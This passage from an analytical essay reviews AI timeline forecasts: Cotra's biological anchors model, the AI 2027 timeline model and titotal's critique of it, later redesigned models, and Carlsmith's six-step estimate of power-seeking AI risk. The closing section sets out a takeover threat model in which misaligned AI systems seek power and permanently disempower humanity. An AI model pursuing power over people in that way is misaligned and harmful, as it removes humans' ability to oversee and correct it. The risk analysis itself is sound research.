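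In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements and projections, and Alexander applied the same comparison to Cotra's model. On Alexander's account, both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They ignored companies' tendency to train each model for longer. Their main error was on algorithms, which they expected to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch's figure is 3.0. Alexander puts their expected growth in effective compute at 3.6 times a year, against an actual rate of 10.7.

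Correcting only the assumption about algorithms raises 3.6 to about 8.3 and cuts the 21.6-year wait to 13 years. All the other corrections together shorten the wait by little more than another year. These figures support Alexander's diagnosis.

Cotra got her figure mainly from Hernandez and Brown (2020), who retrained image classifiers from different years until they performed as well as AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra also used a colleague's summary of a 2013 study of six other fields, which had halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened these times because researchers can directly improve their score on a narrow benchmark, but nobody had yet trained a transformative model to measure progress against.

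Halving every 16 months means improving about 1.7 times a year. Cotra had a sensible argument for adjusting that figure, but she lowered it to 1.3 when she should have raised it. On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment accounts for roughly a third of her error. The other two-thirds came from the paper's own figure, which was already far below 3.0. Alexander says later research found that the apparent pace varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019 researchers had already found most of the easy savings on AlexNet's task, but the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve.

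Alexander's figure of 3.6 also needs checking. Cotra assumed that, from 2025, spending would grow 1.41 times a year and the computation a dollar buys would grow 1.32 times. With algorithms improving 1.3 times a year, the product is 2.4. Crox gives a similar figure, 2.5, for Davidson's original model. At 2.4 times a year, 12 orders of magnitude take almost 32 years, which gives a date close to Cotra's median of 2052, while 3.6 gives 2042. If 2.4 is the fairer figure, slow algorithmic progress explains a little over half of the shortfall in growth, instead of about three-quarters, and computing power explains the rest. But 2.4 somewhat understates the growth Cotra forecast, because she expected spending to grow much faster before 2025 than after it.

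Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers, but Crox made two changes. The new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation required from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², working forward from his estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone moved the date to 2032. The two together gave late 2028, and Crox settled on about 2030 after considering faster and slower scenarios. The correction therefore depends as much on the new estimate of required computation as on better growth data, and Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence.

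### Was the requirement too high as well?

Recent forecasts support the same conclusion. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, it would reach between 10³⁰ and 10³¹ FLOP in 2027. That is just below the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor and about four orders of magnitude below that of her medium-horizon anchor. If such an AI is transformative, the short-horizon anchor, which Cotra weighted at 20%, will have been more accurate than the medium-horizon anchor, which she weighted at 30%. The comparison is rough because training compute excludes the computation a model uses while working on a problem, which has become an important source of ability.

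Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because AI can do tasks that take people hours and is still not AGI. This seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. The length of the tasks an AI can complete doesn't show how often it got feedback in training. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word may still be able to work for a day without help. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to 2040 and put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at 15%, partly because she hoped short-horizon training would be enough.

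### A ceiling that hid the problem

Anyone could have entered a faster rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's spreadsheet, but the forecast date might not have moved much, because the model capped how far that progress could reduce the compute required.

Suppose that computing power grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, Epoch's figure, and that algorithmic progress halves the computing requirement every two years, the rate Cotra chose for the medium-horizon anchor. Closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude then takes 17 years. If algorithms instead improve by a factor of 3 a year, but their total contribution is capped at three orders of magnitude, as Cotra assumed for this anchor, they reach the cap in just over six years. Growth in computing power has to cover the other nine orders, which takes 16.2 years from the start. More than tripling the rate of algorithmic progress, measured in orders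 of magnitude per year, therefore shortens the wait by less than a year. Without the cap, the wait would fall below 12 years.

Cotra's curves level off gradually, whereas this example has a hard stop, so her spreadsheet would give somewhat different numbers. But the example may explain a puzzling defence of the model, which appears in Alexander's 2022 retelling of a critique that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote as a dialogue. A fictional spokesman for Open Philanthropy says that the model "isn't very sensitive" to algorithmic progress and invites critics to try some wildly high value for themselves, and his claim has some merit because of the ceiling.

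Hadshar also found that the model's output barely changed after taking a halving time of 1.6 years from the tournament's superforecasters and lengthening it to 2.7 years to allow for the difference between narrow and general tasks. But Epoch's estimate of threefold improvement a year means that the compute needed halves about every seven and a half months, far faster than the rates Hadshar considered. If that rate has held since 2020, algorithmic efficiency has already improved by almost three orders of magnitude, about as much as Cotra allowed the medium-horizon anchor for the whole century.

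### How the critics did

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) criticised the whole method. He argued that evolution and AI researchers design things so differently that we can't estimate the computation researchers will need from the computation evolution used. He also expected new ideas that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent, much as no amount of money could have bought an aeroplane in 1900. He thought that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, somebody would probably find better ones first, so he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He gave few numbers, though he did offer the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

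Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. He also argued that the method was meant to set bounds on the date, a point he made in the title of another post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The model has held up well as a reason to expect transformative AI this century, but it did much worse in the near term, giving only about an 8% chance of it by 2030.

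Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but it is less clear whether he was right about the cause. Alexander says that no new paradigm has appeared and that existing methods produced results faster than Cotra expected. The one relevant surprise he counts since 2020 came around 2024, when developers began letting AI models do much more computation while answering. He considers it too small to explain the failure of the biological anchors model.

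A reply to Alexander from later in 2026 argues that Yudkowsky's methodological point stands, and that the surprise of 2024 is the kind of thing Yudkowsky had in mind. By the author's estimate, GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, where earlier generations had each increased it about a hundredfold, and yet progress sped up. A commenter who defended Cotra answered that extra computation when a model is used soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

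More generally, the reply argues that rough guesses can be usefully combined only if each has some connection to the truth. If an estimate multiplies five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of four or five, which is often good enough. But if one guess has no connection to the truth, the result doesn't either, and averaging it with other guesses doesn't help. The reply compares Cotra's average to an economist's forecast of 2.5% growth that gives some weight to the Second Coming and some to the arrival of helpful aliens. The two might cancel out, but a prime minister would still wonder how the economist had arrived at the rest. The reply treats the count of nematodes in the evolution anchor as a similar warning sign.

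This is a fair objection to treating the middle anchor as confirmed. Alexander can't tell whether the anchors averaged out to something sensible because the method worked or because Cotra was lucky. But the objection doesn't explain the error that reviewers have measured. People can estimate the yearly improvement in algorithms from data, and Cotra's estimate was wrong by a factor of 2.3. The error mattered because it compounded over decades. Someone who refused to guess how much computation evolution had used could have made the same mistake.

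The blogger Nostalgebraist made a different complaint, that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's Law, the long fall in the price of computing, would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any fixed requirement becomes affordable. Cotra's forecast of the price of computing was fairly accurate. But Nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that she had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that "she spent time on the wrong things". Nostalgebraist was right that one or two inputs decided the result, and the forecast of algorithmic progress was the one that failed.

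Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, came closest. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he predicted faster algorithmic progress. He also objected that the model used single values for its main growth rates, which made its range of dates too narrow. Cotra had put almost all the uncertainty into the compute requirement. If yearly growth is equally likely to be 2.4, 3.6 or 10.7 times, the formula gives dates from 2032 to 2052, even when the gap is known to be exactly 12 orders of magnitude. That puts a third of the probability in the early 2030s, whereas Cotra's full model gave little more than 10% by then.

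Epoch AI later built a timeline model that does what Hobbhahn asked. Its estimate of algorithmic progress, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, comes from a 2022 study of computer vision. The model enters this estimate as a range whose low end, 0.244, is well above Cotra's fastest rate of 0.15.

### What did the disclosure achieve?

Cotra disclosed more than most forecasters do. She published her spreadsheet and code, named her sources and explained her adjustments. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and that there was "massive room for judgment". She expected many readers to change her figure.

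Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, recalls going through the spreadsheet at the time, changing each input to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030, close to Crox's result in 2025. A critic later asked him why, if the model could produce either 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepts that they still play a central part. When he made his changes, nobody else could tell whether he was correcting the model or fitting it to a date he already believed. The published inputs let people see where he and Cotra disagreed, but it took several years of data to decide who was right.

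The warnings were also hard to use. Cotra flagged algorithmic progress as her least researched input, but she called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and described hardware prices as "the most likely to be knowably mistaken". These statements may all have been true, but none of them specified how many years of the forecast depended on each input.

Most of the attention went to the compute requirement, which is difficult to estimate. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, an outside review, notes that Cotra's distribution for it spans more than 20 orders of magnitude and that she spent most of her time on it. Some reviewers also focused on it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent two months, at about ten hours a week, on the evolution anchor and proposed an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP to replace Cotra's 10⁴¹. Their work is useful, but the new bound is only 0.7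 orders of magnitude lower. By the formula, that moves the date by a little over a year at the slower growth rate, and only in the branch to which Cotra gave 10%.

In December 2022 Epoch published better data on algorithms, estimating that the computation required was halving about every nine months. Davidson's 2023 model still used a rate close to Cotra's, and Crox didn't rerun the model with the faster figure until two years later. The error was visible throughout, and fixing it took little more than changing a few cells, but nobody was responsible for fixing it. Meanwhile, the date spread without Cotra's warnings. She had called her report a work in progress and asked people not to post its key graphs on social media.

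The admission would have been more useful if it had included how many years the forecast could shift. Correcting algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by more than eight years using Alexander's growth figures, and by about fifteen using Cotra's own figures for the years after 2025. A formal sensitivity analysis could have shown this in 2020, but only if it had tested algorithmic progress as fast as threefold a year and lifted the ceiling on that progress at the same time.

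## What did outside review of the AI 2027 timeline model find?

Outsiders found serious errors in the AI 2027 timeline model within months, mostly by reading its code. It had taken years of new data to show where the previous prominent model, biological anchors, had gone wrong. The newer model accompanied *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and may then kill everyone, depending on what governments do. The AI Futures Project published the story in April 2025, and almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

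*Timelines Forecast*, by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), is the appendix to the AI 2027 story that estimates when an AI company will first have a "superhuman coder". A company reaches that point when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. None of the story's authors had 2027 as an overall median, but they argued that the year was plausible and offered the model as support.

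In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who claims no special expertise in AI, published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The review examined the timeline model's text and its roughly 300 lines of code. Eli Lifland checked it for factual errors before publication.

### Extending the time horizon

METR measures time horizons by giving AIs software tasks that it has also timed people doing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Lifland and Jurkovic wrote, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded on average 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every three and a half months since 2024, but the faster rate was based on only a few models.

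The forecast's simpler method, time-horizon extension, continues this trend until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland and Jurkovic agreed on a current doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9, but they disagreed widely about the horizon required. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of working time, while Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but he set a longer horizon for METR's tasks because they are tidier and the people METR timed were often new to the code. In one comparison, they took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's software.

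Ten years of work is 20,000 hours, so getting there from 15 minutes takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months at 4.5 months each. Lifland gave this steady, "exponential" growth a 45% chance. He gave another 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the 16.3 doublings take 37 months. He gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down.

The model then adds four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than they release. It also assumes that AI speeds up AI research along the way, which cuts the remaining time almost in half. With Lifland's central values, the total is a little over three years in the exponential case and under two in the superexponential one.

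### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR also built. The forecasters estimate when AI will match the best humans on these tasks, then how much more progress is needed to reach a superhuman coder, which they divide into seven gaps. The professional forecasters at FutureSearch made their own estimates, and say in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that they agreed with the AI Futures Project on the steps. The table gives the median size of each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

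| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

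Adding medians isn't strictly valid, but the sums explain most of the difference between the forecasters' overall medians, which were 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. A reader can also see where the forecasters disagree. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same dates for RE-Bench and disagreed most about feedback. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents working on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so the agents might struggle on projects that nobody scores.

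Most of the gap sizes are guesses about systems that didn't exist yet. *Comments on AI 2027*, another outside critique, argues that people are bad at predicting which abilities a job requires, so they tend to discover more gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. The model allows for this only in its row for any other gaps, where FutureSearch's figure is almost three times Lifland's.

### Infinity in 45 months

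titotal's best-known finding concerns the superexponential curve. Let T₀ be the time the first doubling takes and α the fraction by which each later doubling is shorter than the one before. The doublings then take T₀, T₀(1 − α), T₀(1 − α)² and so on. This is a geometric series, and the first n doublings take

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T₀ ÷ α, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Lifland and Jurkovic used T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, which makes the time horizon infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. The formula gives meaningless results for any later date. When titotal calculated the horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number, −2542 − 11372i.

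Neither the starting horizon nor the horizon that a superhuman coder needs appears in T₀ ÷ α. On the superexponential curve, ten doublings from 15 minutes take about 29 months and reach 256 hours, slightly more than Jurkovic's requirement. If AI could only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, it would need another 36 doublings. These would add more than 13 years on a steady exponential, but on the superexponential curve all 46 doublings would still take just under 45 months.

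When a Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the actual simulation, the most likely arrival date stayed in mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because the runs with exponential growth responded to the change. The full model's results therefore depended on how capable AI was at the start, though close to half of its runs were insensitive to it.

titotal accepts that a curve which breaks down eventually can still be a fair approximation for a few years, and the simulation does stop once it reaches the required horizon. The more damaging point is that the result depends heavily on α, and Lifland and Jurkovic had set it at exactly 10% in every run without explaining why. Over Lifland's 16.3 doublings, an α of 5% gives 51 months and an α of 15% gives 28. When Lifland gave α a range in May 2025, the median moved by only one month, but that is weak evidence that α doesn't matter.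 High and low values pull the date in opposite directions, so they can widen the forecast without moving its middle.

### Running the model backwards

The "exponential" case was not exponential either. The model assumes that AI speeds up research, so doubling times shorten in every scenario. With Lifland's central values, the doubling time in the exponential case falls from a little over four months at the start to about one month by the end. Someone who chose this case over the superexponential one would still have been assuming a rising growth rate.

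titotal then ran the speedup equation backwards from 2025, which its authors had not done. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. But Jurkovic had written in the same document that AI tools were making algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. The equation also gave speedup factors below 1 for earlier years, as if AI assistance had once slowed researchers down.

titotal blamed the equation, and Lifland later traced the problem to a coding error. The model starts with AI making algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast and ends, in Lifland's version, with 8.5 times. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, and then add 1. This would give a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code interpolated the whole factor instead and gave 3.06.

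In the model, half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, so the error affected total progress less than algorithmic progress. By a rough calculation, the 77 months of progress in Lifland's exponential case take about 40 months with the published code and about 50 with the formula he intended. In the full simulation, correcting the error moved the median by about nine months.

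### A curve fit and a graph that weren't in the model

In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores on RE-Bench and concluded that AI would match the best humans in 2026. titotal searched the code and found nothing that used this fit. The forecasters had instead entered their own date ranges. The fitted curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, whereas Lifland entered September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic entered August 2025 to November 2026.

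Lifland says the fit informed these estimates, and the write-up listed them. titotal at first said it had left them out, but withdrew the charge when the authors pointed to the table. Still, a reader who saw a curve fitted to data would reasonably have assumed that the simulation was based on that data, when it was based on two people's judgment.

titotal also objected that the authors had guessed the curve's ceiling, a score of 2.0. When he let the data choose, the curve levelled off near the best AI score so far, about 0.6, and AI never caught up with the best humans. The authors were right to reject that result, because one in ten human attempts had already scored above about 1.2. Still, a fit that needs its most important number from outside the data is not much of an extrapolation.

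Another problem was a graph on the *AI 2027* website that showed time horizons curving sharply upwards. Its caption said that each doubling was 15% easier than the last, although the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the model hadn't produced the curve, which he had meant as a rough illustration. Scott Alexander, who wrote the story's text, and Daniel Kokotajlo had both posted new AI results next to versions of this curve and said they fitted, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call". The team later found that another coding error had made the curve differ from its caption.

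### Six curves through the same points

titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's data on eleven AI models, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. One curve had the same form as the *AI 2027* curve, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%. Its time horizon becomes infinite after about four and a half years, so it sets no limit on what AI can do by 2030. The other bends upwards more gently and gives a time horizon of a few months in 2030.

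He then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible argument about which data points to trust. The dates show when each curve reaches the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

| Assumption about growth | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
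| Steady growth at the faster pace seen since 2024 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| A gentler upward bend | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at the pace seen since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorses none of these curves and doesn't consider them equally likely. Reading down a column, the shape of the curve moves the date by five years or more, even without the last row. Reading across, Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement about the required horizon moves it by up to four years. No amount of care over the eleven data points would have settled either question.

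### What the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project replied briefly in June and at length in December, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It thanked titotal for finding the interpolation error and agreed that it should have checked how the model behaved when run backward in time. It dropped one argument for superexponential growth, about the shrinking delay between training and release, after titotal showed that the argument supported the opposite conclusion, if anything. It also admitted that the RE-Bench step had little purpose and was partly a result of deadline pressure, and apologised for the graph.

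The project had offered to pay for useful criticism. It gave $500 to titotal and another $500 to Peter Johnson, whose suggestions had already led Lifland to revise the model in May. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

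Eighteen of those 27 months came from the May revision and nine from the interpolation error. The largest change, worth 13 months, was to allow for diminishing returns, where each further improvement in software takes more research than the last. So the finding about infinity moved the date less than correcting a missing subtraction and adding diminishing returns did. Running the model backwards had exposed the missing subtraction, and Lifland says he would have caught it himself if he had tried that before publishing.

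Once Lifland fixed the error, the superexponential curve matched past time horizons much better and the exponential one matched them worse. He attributes the good match largely to luck. He also argues that matching the past shouldn't count for too much, because METR's trend combines three sets of tasks and its earliest measurements are doubtful. An AI with a measured horizon of two seconds may not have a meaningful horizon.

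### Should the curve reach infinity?

The authors continued to defend superexponential growth and now think they should have given it a probability above 45%. Their main argument is that a time horizon compares AI with people. If an AI is better than people at coding tasks of every length, no task is long enough to bring its success rate below 80%, so its horizon is infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. METR's researchers had made the same argument.

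titotal found infinite horizons absurd, since an AI that could do tasks requiring a thousand years of human work would already be extraordinarily powerful. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If the horizon measures how hard a task is in itself, some task will always be too hard. If it only measures how long people take, an AI just has to do whatever people can do.

The AI 2027 forecasters have the stronger argument here, but it shows only that the curve must bend upwards eventually. Their forecast needed it to bend by a particular amount from 2025 onwards. For that, they rely on the looser idea that long projects mostly test planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, and that an AI that learns these skills for a one-month project can probably use them in a one-year project.

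Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard different doublings are, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. He got an α of about 7% when comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks, and 30% when comparing a few weeks with a few years. These estimates imply that the curve bends too sharply at short horizons and not sharply enough at long ones. He tried other formulas, found none that was both better and equally simple, and kept the original with an α of about 8%.

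The AI 2027 team also rejects the 15-nanosecond test. They reply that if doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen T₀. This is consistent, and the adjustment makes a great difference. With α at 10%, an AI that starts 36 doublings further back would need about 16 years for its first doubling and 160 years to reach 15 minutes. But the published code didn't make this adjustment, and nothing warned users that if they changed the starting horizon, they had to change T₀ too.

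Other disputes remain open. titotal wanted a range for the starting horizon, but the authors think this would hardly change the result. He also thought the model had far too many parameters for eleven data points, so modellers could easily and unknowingly build in the answer they expected. The authors reply that if they left a factor out, they would have to adjust for it by intuition, and that giving it a number is more transparent. They deny that the write-up ever misrepresented the code, though they edited several passages for clarity.

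### Was it right to publish?

titotal's broader complaint is that people were making life decisions on the strength of a weak model. A model should have strong theoretical reasons behind it or a record of matching data, he argues, and this one had neither. He declined to offer an alternative forecast and advised people to make plans that can survive extreme uncertainty.

Lifland answers that everyone has to rely on some view of when advanced AI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is weighing a large expense now against a career that may last forty years. If they ignore AI because the forecasts are speculative, they are in effect assuming it is far off. The AI Futures Project adds that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". On this view, planning for extreme uncertainty includes planning for AI that arrives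 soon.

Other commentators mostly welcomed the exchange. *The practical value of flawed models* praises titotal's technical work but finds him "way more confident" in his philosophical conclusions than his technical ones. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi says the way to attract criticism this good is to post a wrong answer at length and then listen.

Lifland's argument justifies building and publishing a model, but not letting readers think it rested on data when it rested largely on judgment. In December 2025 the team added a notice to the forecast stating that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The team also later said it had picked the story's date before finishing the model, using one member's median and a crude early version of the gaps method. The calculation is therefore better understood as a check on whether 2027 was plausible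 than as the source of the date.

### The redesigned model

At the end of December 2025 the team replaced both methods with a single one, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its first milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model still extrapolates METR's time horizons to the length such an AI would need, but as a function of effective compute instead of calendar time. If companies run short of chips, money or researchers, the trend slows. As AI takes over coding, researchers can run experiments sooner and the trend speeds up, though experiments also need computing power and further improvements get harder to find. The simulation starts in 2012, so anyone can compare its early years with what happened.

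With Lifland's central values, the old time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential, while the new one predicts December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller boost from AI before it can do all the coding, one to the computing power that experiments need, one to slower growth in computing power and staff, and one to new parameter values, mainly for time horizons. Most of the shift came from changes to the model's structure. The team says it hadn't realised the old model assumed that software improvements would never get harder to find. It also says that fixing such problems changed its views more than any new evidence about AI had.

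The redesigned model still had the weakness titotal had found. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa reviewed the new model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He counted 33 parameters and reported that changing one of them, again the rate at which doublings get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubted that anyone could estimate that rate precisely, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

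Kwa built an alternative with eight parameters and no time horizons. It tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If automated tasks take almost no time and people do the rest, research labour speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f)

so automating half the tasks doubles the speed and automating 99% of them multiplies it by 100. Faster research produces better software, which lets AI do more tasks. Kwa started f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, never let it reach 100%, and got a median date of 2032 for 99% automation. The results depended mainly on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and on how much better AI must become to automate further tasks.

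This is some evidence that the larger model's forecasts don't depend on its complexity. It isn't independent, because Kwa borrowed the main ideas from that model and describes his inputs as "basically educated guesses" drawn from other timeline models and from asking around. He also can't test his version on the past, since AI did very little AI research before 2025.

### From time horizons to coding uplift

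In April 2026 the AI Futures Project was still relying on time horizons, and new measurements led it to predict earlier dates. METR had revised its method and tested newer models, and the faster trend since 2024 had continued. Lifland cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo cut his to 4. With α at 8%, Lifland's change makes the curve reach infinity about a year earlier. His median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

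Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. The AI Futures Project attributes the change to the "impressiveness" of Claude Opus 4.6. It removes 1.6 doublings from his forecast, which would take up to six months at his doubling time. His forecast moved partly because AI was improving faster on METR's tasks and partly because a new model had impressed him. An auditor can check the first reason against METR's data, but not the second.

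Kokotajlo had already written in December that he was uneasy about depending so much on METR's trend. He didn't know whether AI would need a horizon of one month or a hundred years, a difference of ten doublings. METR might also have to stop measuring, since longer tasks cost far more to build and to have people complete for timing. He would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, but there was too little data.

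By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues thought there was enough to try, and coding uplift became their preferred method. They assume that the uplift minus 1, meaning the extra speed that AI provides, doubles at regular intervals. Then

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. On these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times the engineers' unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

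Forecasts based on uplift depend less on the chosen threshold than forecasts based on time horizons. Using an uplift of 32, as the full model suggests, instead of 20 adds less than four months. By contrast, raising the required time horizon from one month to a hundred years adds more than three years of steady growth, even with a doubling time of four months.

The weakest input is now the starting value, the current uplift from AI. A METR study found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April 2026, gave an average estimate of 4, which may well have been an overestimate. In Kokotajlo's formula, the Automated Coder is about 33 months away if current uplift is 1.2 and about 13 months away if it is 4.

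Kokotajlo's doubling time also rests on judgment. The answers of Anthropic's staff had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. Adjusting for the newest model being unusually good for its date lengthens that to three and a half months. He then chose five, partly out of respect for colleagues whose "subjective sense" was that progress was slower.

The August update added revenue as a further alternative. In December the AI Futures Project had described a crude version based on the leading AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The August version links the leading company's revenue to its AI's capabilities and stops when revenue reaches the level that an Automated Coder would bring in. Revenue is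 easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers. The forecasters also have to guess the stopping level, just as they had to guess the required time horizon.

Each forecaster weighted the three methods and then adjusted the result by judgment. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, all assuming nobody slows development. They differed far more about how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was 2070.

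Lifland and colleagues were surprised and somewhat encouraged that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave such similar dates. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had supplied the inputs, but the same three forecasters chose the required horizon, the current uplift and the revenue threshold. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have leaned towards values that confirmed what they already believed.

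## Does breaking catastrophe into steps expose the assumptions or distort the answer?

Trend lines can help date the arrival of advanced AI, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to extrapolate from. People who want an explicit model of the risk usually build a decomposition tree. They break the outcome into steps and give each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. Ben's estimate was a tree with two steps, and a much more heavily reviewed one has six.

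### Six steps to losing control

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, examined one way AI could cause a catastrophe, in which people lose control of systems that seek power because something is wrong with their objectives. He focused on what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

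Each probability in the table assumes that all the steps above it happen by 2070.

| Step | Probability | Running product | A reason it might not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: developers can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be slower |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Narrower systems may do most of the work |
| Hard alignment: safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Training and testing may remove most power-seeking |
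| Major failures: deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller accidents may prompt people to act first |
| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain the damage |
| Catastrophe: this destroys most of the potential value of the future | 95% | 5.1% | The future that AI creates might be a good one |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six steps. He calls his numbers unstable. Low and high inputs gave him totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

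In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, without saying which steps had changed. If he had become certain that APS systems will be feasible, the product would rise only to 7.9%, so he must have changed his mind about a later step or about routes to catastrophe outside the six steps. Readers can't tell which, so this revision is as hard to audit as Ana's number.

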